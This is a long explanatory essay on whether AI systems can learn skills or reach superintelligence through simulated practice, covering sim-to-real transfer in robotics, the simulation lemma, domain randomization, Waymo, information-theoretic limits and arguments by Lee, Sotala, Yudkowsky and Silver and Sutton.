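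If learning in other simulations became more efficient by the same factor of 200, 5,000 years of practice would teach as much as a million do today. OpenAI Five's 2019 system could have produced 5,000 years of Dota in twenty days. Nobody has shown that the factor carries over from Atari to orchards or surgery, but a superintelligent learner would presumably draw better conclusions from what it sees than today's algorithms do. Although a poor learner could still be bad at the job after a million years of practice, a superintelligent one might become very skilled with far less.

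The island agents differed a great deal, even though they used the same model in the same world and ran for thirty hours each. Eight reached the highest point and recorded how to climb to it. Agent 12 never recorded how to jump onto a platform. It spent most of its time laying out shapes on the ground, including a butterfly and a sailboat, and never set foot on a hill.

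## Whether skills learned in simulation work on real machines

Six of the island agents found that a block flies much higher if they throw it in mid-jump. The trick would also work with a real block if the extra height comes from the jumper's upward speed carrying over to the block, which is ordinary physics, but not if it comes from the way the program handles a moving hand. An agent can't tell which from inside the simulation, because the block goes equally high either way.

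### A grip that holds only in simulation

Suppose a robot hand learns to lift a 0.2-kilogram cup between two fingers. Friction holds the cup up, and the friction on each side can't exceed the force of the finger times a friction coefficient. The cup therefore stays put only if

force per finger ≥ weight ÷ (2 × friction coefficient)

Suppose a robot learns in simulation to lift a cup weighing about 2 newtons with two fingers. The simulator uses a friction coefficient of 0.8, so 1.2 newtons of force per finger is enough to hold the cup. The real cup is smooth and slightly damp, with a coefficient of 0.4, so it needs 2.5 newtons per finger and would slip from the grip the robot learned.

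Designers often penalize effort slightly to discourage jerky movements. Early in training, the policy squeezes the cup with 3 newtons, which would hold it both in simulation and in reality. With more practice, it learns to save effort and settles at 1.3 newtons. On the real cup, this grip supports only about half the weight, and the cup slides to the floor.

Real simulators have many inaccuracies that a policy can exploit. *Fifty Failures a Day*, a newsletter essay, describes how the MuJoCo engine softens contact, so every surface acts like a very stiff spring and a robot's fingers sit slightly inside the jar they are holding. A human viewer wouldn't notice the overlap, but over millions of attempts a policy can learn to rely on it or on the simplified friction.

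### How a small error grows

An error of this kind matters more the longer the task lasts. Michael Kearns and Satinder Singh proved a theorem about this, which researchers call the *simulation lemma*. In simple form:

error in expected reward ≤ p × H²

H is the planning horizon, the number of steps over which future rewards count. With the discount of 0.99 from the last section, it is 100 steps. The error rate p is the share of probability that the simulator assigns to the wrong next state at each step. The formula assumes that each step earns between 0 and 1 points and that the simulator calculates the reward correctly.

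Suppose a robot carries a cup, makes 50 decisions a second and earns a point for every step in which the cup stays upright. The simulator has an error rate of 0.1 per cent. Over 100 steps, or two seconds, the simulated score can differ from the real one by at most 10 points out of 100. Over 1,000 steps, the limit rises to all 1,000 points, so a perfect simulated score doesn't rule out a real score of zero.

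The error can grow with the square of the number of steps because mistakes carry forward. If the simulated cup tips at step 50 and the real one doesn't, every later step is wrong as well. The chance that the simulation has diverged from reality grows with each step, and the total error is the sum of these chances over all the steps.

For long horizons, the formula exaggerates. Lobel and Parr (2024), in *An Optimal Tightness Bound for the Simulation Lemma*, point out that it keeps adding new errors even after the two worlds have nothing left in common. They derived the smallest limit that is always valid, which for long horizons is roughly

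error in expected reward ≤ H × (p × H) ÷ (1 + p × H)

For the cup, still with an error rate of 0.1 per cent, the two limits compare as follows.

| Horizon | Duration | Highest possible reward | Original limit | Lobel and Parr's limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 steps | 2 seconds | 100 | 10 | 9 |
| 1,000 steps | 20 seconds | 1,000 | 1,000 | 500 |
| 10,000 steps | 3 minutes 20 seconds | 10,000 | 100,000 | 9,100 |

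These limits apply to a single policy run in both the simulator and the real world. A policy trained in an inaccurate simulator can fall short of the best possible real-world policy by up to twice these limits, which at 1,000 steps is the entire reward.

The apple tree from the last section takes 4.7 billion decisions to bear fruit. The simulator's error rate would have to be at most about one in 40 billion to keep the error over that many decisions below a tenth of the reward.

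Lobel and Parr's limit describes the worst case. In the example they use to prove it, a single wrong step leads to a state with no reward and no way back, much like dropping a cup. But a robot that stumbles and regains its balance loses only about a second of reward, and it can determine its position from its next measurement.

### When more practice makes things worse

The cup example also shows why extra practice can do harm. Training selects whatever scores well in simulation, whether it reflects real skill or exploits an error in the simulator. Once the policy has learned most of the useful skills, further gains come increasingly from exploiting errors. As the grip force fell from 3 newtons to 1.3, the simulated score kept rising while the real grip went from secure to useless.

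*A Survey on Model-based Reinforcement Learning* (2022) gives a second version of the lemma that covers this case for models that learn from recorded data. Its limit has one term for the model's errors on the recorded behaviour and another for how far the new policy has moved from that behaviour, which can be far after a million years of simulated practice.

As part of OpenAI's project to solve a Rubik's Cube with a Shadow robot hand, Akkaya, Andrychowicz and colleagues (*Solving Rubik's Cube with a Robot Hand*, 2019) trained a network on simulated images to recognise the cube's orientation. When all the images had the same lighting and colours, the network learned features specific to the renderer's images, and its error was 4 degrees in simulation but 129 degrees on real images. When the team varied the images at random, the error rose to 6.5 degrees in simulation but fell to 7.8 degrees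 on real images.

### Fitting the simulator to the machine

The most direct remedy is to measure the real machine and correct the simulator. For the cup, a tilted board is enough to measure friction. The friction coefficient is the tangent of the angle at which the cup starts to slide, so if it slides at 22 degrees, the coefficient is about 0.4.

A hand takes more work to simulate accurately. Akkaya and colleagues sent the same commands to a real and a simulated hand while both moved freely, and recorded the joint positions. The recordings visibly differed. In the real fingers, one joint bends before the next, as in a human finger, but in the simulated fingers both joints bent by about the same amount. The team added a tendon and pulleys to each simulated finger, then adjusted the model's parameters to minimize the difference between the recordings.

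They matched the simulated cube to the real one only roughly. Their model has 26 separate pieces, and with square edges it tolerated too little misalignment, so they bevelled each edge by 1.4 millimetres.

A simulator fitted to a real machine also goes out of date when the machine changes. One of the team's older policies had turned a plain block to an average of 18.8 target positions in a row before failing. When the team modified the hand and ran the policy again, the average fell to 4.0.

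### Varying the physics at random

Nobody can measure everything, so most teams also use *domain randomization*. The program gives each simulated copy its own friction, masses, motor strengths and delays, drawn at random from a range. If the cup's friction coefficient varies between 0.3 and 1, a policy that always grips with the same force needs about 3.3 newtons. That holds the real cup but squeezes it harder than necessary, which could crack an egg.

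A policy with a memory can do better by starting with a gentle grip and tightening it if it detects the cup slipping. It then learns how to identify the physical conditions it is in, as well as how to grip.

Choosing the ranges by hand is difficult. If they are too narrow, the real machine may lie outside them, and if they are too wide, the policy learns nothing at first. Akkaya and colleagues automated the choice:

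1. Start with a single simulated world, based on measurements of the real hand.
2. Set one property, such as gravity, to the edge of its current range, and draw the others at random.
3. Test the policy there. If it does well, widen the range. If it does badly, narrow it.
4. Repeat with other properties while training continues.

By the end of training, gravity in the cube simulations ranged from 6 to 14 metres per second squared, and the cube's mass from 36 to 158 grams. The table shows the average number of consecutive target positions each policy reached with the plain block, out of a maximum of 50. The three middle rows are stages of one training run.

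| Training | In simulation | On the real hand |
|---|---|---|
| Ranges chosen by hand, 13.8 days | 42.5 | 2.7 |
| Automatic ranges, 0.6 days | 21.0 | 1.4 |
| Automatic ranges, 4.4 days | 34.4 | 3.2 |
| Automatic ranges, 13.8 days | 40.5 | 13.3 |
| Automatic ranges, much longer and on more machines | 46.7 | 32.0 |

The policies in the first and fourth rows had the same amount of training and nearly the same simulated score, but one did five times as well as the other on the real hand. The real-hand results are averages of only ten trials and vary a lot, though the difference is large.

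The team also found signs that the policy adapts to each environment. In simulated tests with the Rubik's Cube, the policy's first attempt at turning the whole cube over took about 1.6 seconds longer than later attempts, which took around four seconds. When the researchers erased the policy's memory partway through, the policy slowed down again. A second network, given only the memory, predicted with over 80 per cent accuracy whether the cube was larger or smaller than average.

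Random variation covers only what the designer thinks to vary. The team added random disturbances to stand in for effects missing from the simulator, but if no simulated world contains a damp cup, the policy may never learn to handle one.

### Rebuilding a real scene

Another approach is to copy a particular place. World Labs' *Building Worlds That Train Robots* (2026) describes a system from SceniX, a robotics company that joined World Labs in July 2026. Its engineers record the real robot, its cameras, the surroundings, the objects and some demonstrations of the task, and turn them into an interactive simulation. To check the simulation, they run a fixed sequence of movements both in it and on the real robot, and compare the results. They then vary the lighting, clutter, object positions and physics to create thousands of versions for training.

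World Labs reports policies that trained without real data and then worked for an hour without human help. One led a power cord around a refrigerator, one plugged and unplugged cables, and others moved test tubes or picked single pencils out of a pile. These are the company's own claims, and it gives no success rates for the trained policies. Although the policies trained without real data, the simulation itself starts from recordings of the real task.

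World Labs tested more systematically whether simulation can predict which policy is better. For a task in which one robot arm hands a cube to another, its engineers ran each version of a policy 2,000 times in simulation and 100 times on the real robot. According to World Labs, policies that did better in simulation also did better in reality. A team that only wants to choose between policies can therefore use a simulator that gets the absolute success rates wrong.

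### Finishing on the real robot

A policy trained in simulation can also continue learning on the physical machine. The machine attempts the task, and the learning algorithm adjusts the policy based on the results. This corrects errors caused by things nobody thought to model, such as a worn joint. But someone has to reset the task after each attempt, for example by putting a cup back in place, and cameras have to measure what could be read directly from the simulator.

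Real robots also can't practise faster than real time. Ten thousand half-minute attempts take one robot three and a half days, not counting the time spent on resets. In the reference case, a robot that practised nonstop alongside the simulation would add ten days of real experience to a million simulated years. Those ten days could still matter a lot, since the DayDreamer robot learned to walk from an hour of real movement.

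Many teams return to the simulator instead. *Learning Sim-to-Real Humanoid Locomotion in 15 Minutes* (Seo, Sferrazza and colleagues, 2025) describes the usual cycle, in which engineers train a policy, run it on the robot, find a mismatch, correct the simulation and train again from the beginning. Fast simulation shortens each round from days to minutes, but every round still includes a test on the real machine.

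### Thirteen thousand years with a Rubik's Cube

Akkaya and colleagues trained their Rubik's Cube policy for several months on 64 GPUs and 920 machines with 32 processor cores each, improving the simulator along the way. The policy gathered about 13,000 years of experience, roughly 1/77 of the reference case. An existing program supplied the list of moves, and the policy only had to carry them out with one hand.

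The team tested each policy by giving the hand a solved cube and a fixed scrambling sequence of 43 moves, which is as hard to carry out as solving the scrambled cube. They ran ten trials per policy and counted how many moves the hand made before it dropped the cube or got stuck. The best policy averaged 26.8 moves. It got at least halfway through the sequence in six of its ten trials and finished it in two.

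That version relied on a cube whose internal sensors reported the angle of each face. When the policy had to estimate the angles from camera images instead, it got halfway in two trials and never finished. An earlier policy with hand-picked ranges had averaged 1.8 moves, even with the sensors.

Two successes in ten trials are compatible with a true success rate between about 3 and 56 per cent. But the policy was surprisingly robust to physical disturbances. It could still make several moves when the researchers put a rubber glove on the hand, tied some of its fingers together or poked the cube with a toy giraffe.

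### Walking

Walking skills learned in simulation transfer much better to real robots. Figure's *Natural Humanoid Walk Using Reinforcement Learning* describes simulating thousands of copies of the company's humanoid Figure 02, each with slightly different physics. One policy learned to control them all on varied ground and through slips, trips and shoves, collecting years of experience in a few hours. It then worked on the real robot without further training. According to Understanding AI's *robot startups are trying everything*, practically every company that makes humanoids now trains them to walk this way. The start-up Skild claims that after 1,000 simulated years, its policy could control a four-legged robot even when engineers had sawn its legs in half.

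In December 2025, Seo and colleagues produced the walking policies mentioned in the last section, which took 15 minutes to train. The policies were for two humanoids, the Unitree G1 and the Booster T1. In training, they used a mix of flat and rough ground, varied mass, friction, motor response and delays, and pushed the simulated robots every five to ten seconds. Videos show the policies working on both physical robots. A G1 also performed a dance of more than two minutes, with a policy that took more hardware to train. *ZEST* (2026) extends the approach to athletic movements that a robot learns by imitating motion capture, ordinary video or animation.

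*MuJoCo Playground* (Zakka, Tabanpour and colleagues, 2025) offers the clearest comparison of walking with handling, because the team tried both with the same tools. They trained a four-legged robot to walk, do handstands, stand on its hind legs and get up after a fall. All four skills worked on the real robot without further training, and it coped with uneven ground and moderate shoves. The team also trained a low-cost robot hand to turn a cube. In ten tests, the real hand completed between 1 and 27 rotations before failing, with a median of 3.5. Most often, the cube got wedged between the fingers and the palm. Sometimes two fingers interlocked because the real hand bends slightly under load.

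### Why floors are easier than hammers

Brian Machado, the head of the robot maker Bracket Bot, explains this difference by saying that "the floor doesn't do anything." Lee (2026), who quotes him in *This robotics concept helps explain the jaggedness of frontier capabilities*, contrasts the floor with a hammer. A simulation of a hammer has to include all the forces and friction between the handle and the hand, and a slight error in them can produce a technique that works only in simulation. Rope, a half-full glass of wine and a balloon are even harder to simulate because they change shape as the robot handles them.

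The hammer example is weaker evidence than it sounds, because it comes from a 2017 experiment with a simulated hand. When rewarded for each small step towards hitting the nail, the hand learned to do it after 50 hours of training, but with an awkward grip. With 25 human demonstrations, it learned a better technique in about six hours. Understanding AI attributes the awkward grip partly to imperfect friction in the simulation, but says only that the grip "probably wouldn't work in real life".

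The simulation lemma suggests a second reason why walking transfers better than handling objects. Walking consists of short steps, and a robot that lands badly can often correct itself with the next one, so errors don't have to accumulate, whereas a hand that drops a cup can't recover it. A walking robot can also measure its own joints and tilt directly, while the hand in Zakka and colleagues' experiment had to rely on a single camera that its own fingers sometimes blocked. Kim and colleagues write that transfer has worked best in fairly constrained tasks, among which they include lifting things with a simple gripper. Zakka and colleagues' gripper lifted a small block in all 12 of its real trials, though it could move only within one vertical plane.

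### Shirts, bags and cables in 2026

*FoldNet++* (Chen, Wei and colleagues, 2026) reported success rates of over 90 per cent for policies that trained only on simulated data and then unfolded and folded real T-shirts. The policies had never encountered these T-shirts, and they worked in unfamiliar surroundings and from any starting position. Two months later, Lee used folding a T-shirt as an example of a task that can't yet be simulated well enough for training. If the trouble lies in objects that are hard to simulate, cloth should transfer badly, but the *FoldNet++* results suggest that it can transfer well.

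Other papers report similar results. *SimWeaver* (2026) reports an average success rate of 91 per cent across five real tasks with soft objects, including plastic bags. In a silk-grasping test, the policy trained in simulation matched one trained on real data, and did better when conditions changed. In *RotateIt! Fast and Reliable Single-Arm Garment Unfolding via Online-Adaptive Dynamic Rotation* (2026), a robot unfolded eight unfamiliar garments with a success rate of 75.6 per cent, only 3.4 points lower than in simulation.

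*FabricBench* (2026) gives the clearest evidence that the skill can come from simulation. A large pretrained robot model called π0.5 failed every real trial on six fabric tasks. After training only on simulated demonstrations, it succeeded in some real trials. The tasks ranked almost the same from easiest to hardest in simulation as in reality, with a rank correlation of 0.94 based on 20 real trials per task.

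Cloth simulation can be good enough to train a robot, although the physics is still wrong in places. *Instant-Fold* (2026) describes a robot that folded eight real garments, but it also lists edges that stuck out stiffly instead of drooping and clothes that slid on a slippery table.

Learning by copying demonstrations probably helps these robots tolerate such errors. Chen and colleagues' program generated 120,000 demonstrations by following rules about where to grip and how to fold, and the policy copied them. SimWeaver and FabricBench also use simulated demonstrations. A million years of trial and error would reward a policy for exploiting faults in the simulated physics, but copying sensible movements doesn't. Folding also doesn't require much precision, because a sleeve that lands a centimetre off still counts as folded.

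These results needed far less experience than the Rubik's Cube hand, which trained for 13,000 simulated years and failed eight times out of ten. SimWeaver used 200 demonstrations per task, which would total less than two hours if each lasted half a minute. Chen and colleagues' whole collection would amount to 83 days if each demonstration lasted a minute.

Combining learning with calculation has worked well for rigid objects. In *Where to Touch, How to Contact* (2026), a policy trained in simulation makes the higher-level decisions about contact, and a controller uses a physics model to work out the movement, replanning as new measurements arrive. This succeeded 88 to 100 per cent of the time on real tasks such as pushing and turning objects. In the team's comparison, a single network that did everything succeeded 35 per cent of the time, and the controller alone never succeeded. Frequent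 replanning keeps the horizon short, so by the lemma errors have less time to grow.

*DexSim2Real* (2026) reports that better random variation in simulation can shrink the gap between simulated and real performance for robot hands. With an ordinary method, the success rate for stacking fell from 88.5 per cent in simulation to 58.3 per cent on the real robot, but it fell only from 93.1 to 85.7 per cent when a large pretrained model helped choose the ranges of variation. These figures should be treated with some caution because the paper gives the same 13.1-point lead over two different competitors.

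Some recent results are poor. *AffordSim* (2026) tested five policies on a real arm, with ten trials for each of four tasks. The best policy succeeded in an average of 25 per cent of trials. It put a banana on a plate in four trials and poured from a scoop into a bowl in three, but hung a mug on a rack in only one, although a mug is rigid and much easier to simulate than a shirt. The tasks that were hardest on the real arm were also the hardest in simulation, so much of the difficulty probably lies in learning them at all.

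Precise contact and liquids remain the weak points of training in simulation. Understanding AI describes a project at the Allen Institute for AI that trained a robot in 94,200 simulated environments. The robot could put an apple on a plate, but the researchers left out tasks that involve inserting pegs, cloth, food, or anything that requires simulating fluids or grains accurately.

### Waymo's simulated miles

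Driverless cars have even more simulated experience. Waymo said in 2021 that its software had driven 20 million miles on real roads and 20 billion in simulation, according to Lee's earlier article for Understanding AI. At an average of 25 miles an hour, that is about 91 years of real driving and 91,000 years of simulated driving. The simulated total is twice OpenAI Five's and about an eleventh of the reference case.

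Lee reported that Waymo's cars crashed much less often than the average human driver. But they sometimes had trouble with unusual traffic and with following directions from police officers and firefighters. He pointed out that many of these situations are hard to simulate, because a realistic simulation of a police officer has to model the officer's mind as well as their body. Lee wrote this before Waymo's taxis carried passengers on freeways, so his assessment describes an earlier stage of the service.

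The safety record doesn't show how much the simulated miles contributed. Waymo also had 20 million miles of real driving, and it used real driving data to check and improve the simulator.

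## What no simulation can teach without real data

Few fields have anything like Waymo's record of real driving to check a simulator against, and this is the core of Lee's case against simulated practice as a route to superintelligence. His argument in Understanding AI has three premises and a conclusion:

1. Practice in a simulator pays off only if the simulator resembles the real world closely enough for the skill to carry over.
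2. Building such a simulator takes real data, including data about failures that nobody has thought of yet.
3. Real data arrive slowly, because somebody has to drive the cars and launch the rockets.
4. In most fields, therefore, simulated practice can't take an AI system far beyond human ability.

Lee was replying to a reader, Isaac King. Lee had written in an earlier article that chess programs can look many moves ahead because chess, unlike most human problems, is deterministic and gives both players complete information. King answered that the real world also "follows a set of relatively simple deterministic rules called 'physics'" and only allows many more moves. He argued that an AI system could therefore simulate physics and train on the results, as a chess program trains on games against itself.

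King has a point about the rules, since repairing a water pump requires no new laws of physics. But to predict what happens next, a simulator also needs the starting state, which is fully visible on a chessboard but not in a pump. Even simple rules can also take an enormous amount of computing to apply. Simulating the small protein for one second would take a supercomputer fourteen years.

Lee's first premise is sound, though the resemblance can be quite loose, as with the shirt-folding robots. How loose depends on the task. According to *Has GPT-6-Astra Achieved Embodied Intelligence?* (2026), researchers have shown that simulation predicts real robots' results for short tabletop tasks, but not for long household activities.

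### A rocket, an invasion and a police officer

Suppose an AI system designs a rocket by testing thousands of launches in a simulated world. The simulator can't track every atom, so its builders have to decide what to leave out, which Lee points out takes knowledge of how rockets fail. Fuel may slosh around in a tank and push the rocket off course. Somebody may order a part that can't stand the heat, or forget a step on the checklist. If the builders know about such a failure, they can probably prevent it without a simulator, and if they don't, they will probably leave it out of the simulation.

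King is right about sloshing. Fuel obeys known equations, so a simulator that treats it as a liquid will show it sloshing even if the builders never thought of that. But a simulator also needs the right numbers to put into those equations. In August 2008, SpaceX lost its third Falcon 1 rocket because a new engine kept pushing slightly after it shut down, and the first stage ran into the second. On the test stand, the surrounding air pressure had hidden this leftover thrust. A simple simulator with the right value for the thrust would have predicted the collision, but nobody had that value until the rocket failed. SpaceX lengthened the pause before separation, and the next rocket reached orbit eight weeks later.

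Lee's second example is a Chinese AI system that looks for the best strategy for invading Taiwan. The outcome depends on the location of Taiwan's troops, weapons China doesn't know about, morale on both sides and American public opinion. No one can derive these from physics, and China can't stage practice invasions to find out. China could vary these unknowns at random, as roboticists do, and train the system on a million simulated Taiwans, which would favour plans that work in many of them. But it still wouldn't know which simulation matched the real Taiwan, and there may be no plan that works in most of them.

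The third example is the police officer directing traffic. A driverless car has to recognise a few dozen gestures and predict what the officer will do next, which takes less than the simulation of the officer's mind that Lee demands. A network could learn much of this from recordings of real officers. Those recordings are real data, so the example supports Lee's second premise, even though his reason for it is too strong.

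### What more computing cannot add

Information theory has a theorem that looks like a proof of the second premise. The *mutual information* between two things, written I(A;B), is the number of bits by which knowing one reduces the uncertainty about the other. One bit halves the number of equally likely possibilities. *From Entropy to Epiplexity* (2026) states the theorem, called the *data-processing inequality*, for a source W, data X that someone collects from it, and anything Y that a computer then produces from X:

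I(Y;W) ≤ I(X;W)

However long a simulator runs, the experience it generates can't contain more information about the real world than its builders put into it.

Suppose the friction coefficient of the damp cup from the last section could have any of eight values, all equally likely, and the builders' measurement rules out four of them, which is one bit of information. The agent can then grip the cup in a billion simulated worlds, and the remaining four values will still be equally likely. Tilting a board with the real cup on it would show within a minute which one is correct.

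Two limits of the inequality matter here. It covers only information that reaches the agent through the simulator, so a system that has already read materials handbooks brings information of its own. It also doesn't account for how hard the information is to use. The rules of chess determine the best opening move, so anyone who has the rules has, in this sense, all the information about that move, yet nobody knows what it is. *From Entropy to Epiplexity* argues that a deterministic calculation can greatly increase the amount of information that a learner with limited computing power can learn from.

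### Consequences nobody had drawn

DeepMind's AlphaZero took advantage of this. Its network began by playing at random. To choose a move, the program searched through possible continuations, using the network to guide which moves it examined and to estimate who was winning. The search found better moves than the network could alone. Training then adjusted the network to predict the move chosen by the search and the eventual winner, so the next search started from better predictions.

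Chess is among the environments that take the least compute to simulate. AlphaZero played 44 million games against itself in nine hours, and after about four hours it was stronger than Stockfish, the leading conventional program. If a game between people takes an hour, that is about 5,000 years of chess, an aggregate speed-up of almost five million. Ten days at this rate would yield 134,000 years, more than an eighth of the reference case. OpenAI Five would have played 2,500 years of Dota in the same ten days.

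AlphaZero found no new information in the sense of the inequality, because a computer with unlimited processing power could work out perfect play from a page of rules. But people had studied Go for more than two thousand years without drawing these consequences from the rules. Professionals have since taken up moves that AlphaZero and its predecessors often played and that teachers used to discourage.

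The same approach should work wherever the rules are complete and a computer can apply them. In his November 2026 article, Lee counts programming and mathematics among these fields. A programming language defines exactly what each program does, and the proof language Lean lets a computer check a proof line by line. He credits much of the recent progress in both fields to having such rules. He expects AI to change most other office work more slowly because it involves other people, whom nobody can simulate well.

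In *Grounded Scaling*, Ding and Wang (2026) similarly argue that more computing amplifies verified information about the real world but supplies none. They want AI systems to learn in real commercial marketplaces, where a cleared payment or a delivered parcel shows whether an action worked. Both work for Alibaba, which runs such marketplaces, so the conclusion suits their employer, but they do name experiments that could refute it.

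### A model that trained only on its own programs

*Self-Play Pretraining with Zero Data* (Cowsik, Dolev and colleagues, 2026), a study from Tel Aviv University and Stanford, examined how much a system can learn without real data. It started with two small, untrained networks. One, the generator, wrote short computer programs, and the other, the learner, tried to predict their output byte by byte.

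The difficulty was choosing a reward for the generator. Rewarding unpredictable output would have favoured random noise, which is as unpredictable as possible and teaches nothing. The team instead rewarded programs that pushed the learner further in the direction it had already been improving. *Self-Play Only Evolves When Self-Synthetic Pipeline Ensures Learnable Information Gain* (2026) describes the target as a "Goldilocks Zone" between data too simple for a given learner and data that still look random to it.

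The team then tested the learner on English text, images, speech, music, code and DNA, none of which it had trained on. The more computing went into self-play, the better it predicted all of them. The improvement followed

error = floor + A × (computing)^(−b)

where A and b are constants that the team fitted to each kind of data. For text, b was 0.123, so ten times as much computing removed about a quarter of the error above the floor. In published work on models trained on real text, the corresponding figure is 10 to 20 per cent. This doesn't make self-play better than reading. The exponent measures how quickly a model approaches its floor, and Cowsik and colleagues expect the floor to be higher for a model that has never seen real text.

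A learner that trained on randomly drawn programs improved much more slowly than one that trained on the generator's programs. The generator had produced the Fibonacci sequence by round 512, while random drawing would have needed more than 53,000 rounds on average.

Self-play also reduced the amount of real data needed for training. A model that began with self-play needed 320 million tokens of audio to finish training, compared with 496 million for one that started from scratch. For images, the figures were 421 and 588 million. However, the two models' accuracy was much closer by the end of training, and the comparison leaves out the computing used for self-play.

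Cowsik and colleagues explain the results by dividing what a model learns into two parts. Patterns such as copying, repetition and nesting occur in almost any kind of data, so a model can learn them from made-up programs. Facts about a particular world have to come from that world, and the team says its method can't provide them. In Science X's *AI learns to predict the world without ever seeing it*, Yoav Levine, who supervised the study, calls it a proof of concept with small models. The largest had fewer than 25 million parameters. The team also used some real text and DNA to choose its training settings, so the method wasn't entirely free of real data.

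The Rubik's Cube hand also needed real data. Its policy could learn in simulation how to estimate a cube's size and weight, but it needed data from the real cube to estimate that cube's size and weight.

### Twenty more days of weather

Even a system with the right facts needs them to be precise, because in a *chaotic* system small errors grow exponentially. Weather is the usual example. If the error in a forecast doubles at a steady rate, better measurements buy

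extra forecast time = doubling time × log₂(improvement in precision)

If forecast error doubles every two days, measurements a thousand times as precise extend the forecast by about 20 days, because a thousandfold improvement is about ten doublings. A millionfold improvement extends it by about 40 days. Forecasting a year further ahead would take measurements about 10⁵⁵ times as precise. In the real atmosphere the gains are probably even smaller, since errors about something as small as a thunderstorm grow much faster than errors about a large storm system.

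A million years of simulated weather doesn't remove this limit on forecasting, which comes from the initial measurements. But practice rarely requires a forecast. The orchard keeper needs to know how often frost strikes in late April, and a simulator can provide typical frosts without predicting the weather on any particular night. To get that frequency right, the simulator's builders need decades of real records, or a climate model that someone has checked against them. Chaos is a bigger problem for a plan that depends on one particular future, such as a landing on a Taiwanese beach six weeks from now.

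### Experiments that take four years

Genewein and colleagues list "real time" among the fundamental limits on a superintelligence. The physical world runs at its own speed, so a system has to wait for any experiment that it can't simulate precisely enough. Their examples are the weather, living organisms, economies and societies. An AI system might think of a new biological mechanism in seconds, but it would have to wait for real cells to grow to confirm it, and the reference case allows only ten days of growth.

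A clever experimenter can still save a lot of time. Suppose the orchard keeper wants to know the smallest amount of water with which a new apple variety will bear well in its fourth year, and has 1,000 amounts to choose from. Trying them one after another could take 4,000 years. If the keeper always tests the middle of the remaining range, each result rules out half of it, so ten rounds are enough. Several plots at once divide the range more finely:

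rounds = log(number of candidates) ÷ log(plots per round + 1)

| Plots per round | Rounds | Years |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 40 |
| 9 | 3 | 12 |
| 31 | 2 | 8 |
| 999 | 1 | 4 |

If every plot gives a clear answer, good choices cut the time from 4,000 years to 40, and more land cuts it to four. Neither can cut it further, because the tree takes four years.

An orchard keeper might find a shortcut, such as a substance in the first summer's leaves that predicts the fourth year's harvest. But someone first has to establish the link using trees that have already borne fruit. Existing orchards of every age can help if the question is about something growers have already tried.

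Automated laboratories are meant to run real experiments faster and choose them better. *Embodied Science* (2026) proposes AI systems that plan an experiment, carry it out, read the instruments and revise the plan, while taking cost and uncertainty into account. *Embodied Science Agents* (2026) explains why such systems still fail. They learn from the literature, so they may choose a stirring speed that splashes liquid out of the flask, or a heating rate that destroys an intermediate product. The planning component can't detect the spill, and the component that moves the equipment can't reason about it. Chemists learn to avoid such mistakes by working at the bench. A simulated bench could teach some of this, but liquids are among the things robot simulators handle worst.

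### Three frames of a falling apple

A superintelligent system might also need fewer experiments because it learns more from each one. Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on the dangers of AI, made the best-known case for this in *That Alien Message* (2008). In his story, humanity receives images from another universe, years apart. Humanity's best minds study each image until the next arrives, and work out the other universe's physics from very little data. Yudkowsky claims that a superintelligence watching an apple fall through a webcam would, by the third frame, be considering general relativity as a hypothesis alongside Newton's theory.

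A webcam video of a falling apple could suggest relativity as a hypothesis to a good enough mathematician, but it couldn't show that relativity was true. Near the Earth's surface, relativity changes Newton's prediction for the apple by roughly one part in a billion. Over a drop of one metre, that is about a nanometre, while one pixel of the video might cover a millimetre. To show that relativity was true, physicists needed observations of Mercury's orbit and of starlight bending around the Sun.

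Genewein and colleagues have the opposite intuition about current AI. They think it highly improbable that a model trained on as much text as today's models, all of it limited to scientific knowledge from before Newton, would reason its way to general relativity. This doesn't contradict Yudkowsky's thought experiment, because his is about an ideal reasoner and theirs is about a language model. Neither thought experiment is evidence about where a real superintelligence would fall between those two.

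In *How Feasible Is the Rapid Development of Artificial Superintelligence?*, Kaj Sotala discusses a tournament in which volunteers predicted political events. The best of them were more accurate about events 300 days away than the other participants were about events 100 days away, and they beat professional analysts who had access to classified information. This suggests that some people can get much more out of the same facts than others. But another study found that experts' long-term political forecasts were no better than those of ordinary newspaper readers. Sotala accepts that prediction has limits but sees no reason to think that humans are close to them.

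He also points out that feedback doesn't have to come from new experience. Strong chess players spend more time studying recorded games than playing. They guess the grandmaster's next move, look it up and try to understand what they missed. An AI system could do the same with millions of recorded conversations, checking its guesses against what people really said. This weakens Lee's third premise, because a computer can get recorded data as fast as it can download them. Recorded data would help a great deal with the police officer's gestures, but much less with Taiwan's secret weapons or an engine that nobody has fired in a vacuum. Sotala expects that physics would probably need new experiments.

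### Silver and Sutton's era of experience

Silver and Sutton (2025), in *Welcome to the Era of Experience*, predict that AI agents will reach superhuman ability by learning mostly from the results of their own actions. They argue that human data can't take a system much beyond what humans know, so agents should learn over long periods and be rewarded for measurable results in the world, such as a person's resting heart rate, rather than for human opinions of their answers. The Decoder's *The next leap in AI depends on agents that learn by doing* links the essay to Sutton's older view that general methods using a lot of computing outperform methods built on human insight in the long run.

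Silver and Sutton's "Welcome to the Era of Experience" places AlphaZero and similar programs in an earlier "era of simulation". They argue that those methods did very well on closed problems with exact rewards but didn't carry over to the open-ended problems of the real world. They also accept that a new drug will still need trials that nobody can finish overnight, and suggest that such delays could slow AI's improvement of itself.

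Silver's plan to put agents into simulations at Ineffable Intelligence is therefore surprising. The simulations might teach agents how to investigate an unfamiliar world, and the agents would then learn the facts from the real one. For that purpose, the simulated worlds would need variety more than accuracy, and the results of Cowsik and colleagues are mildly encouraging. If the simulations are meant to replace the real world, however, Lee's objections apply in full. Silver was reluctant to describe the simulations, so it isn't clear which use he intends, though his flat-earth example fits the first better.
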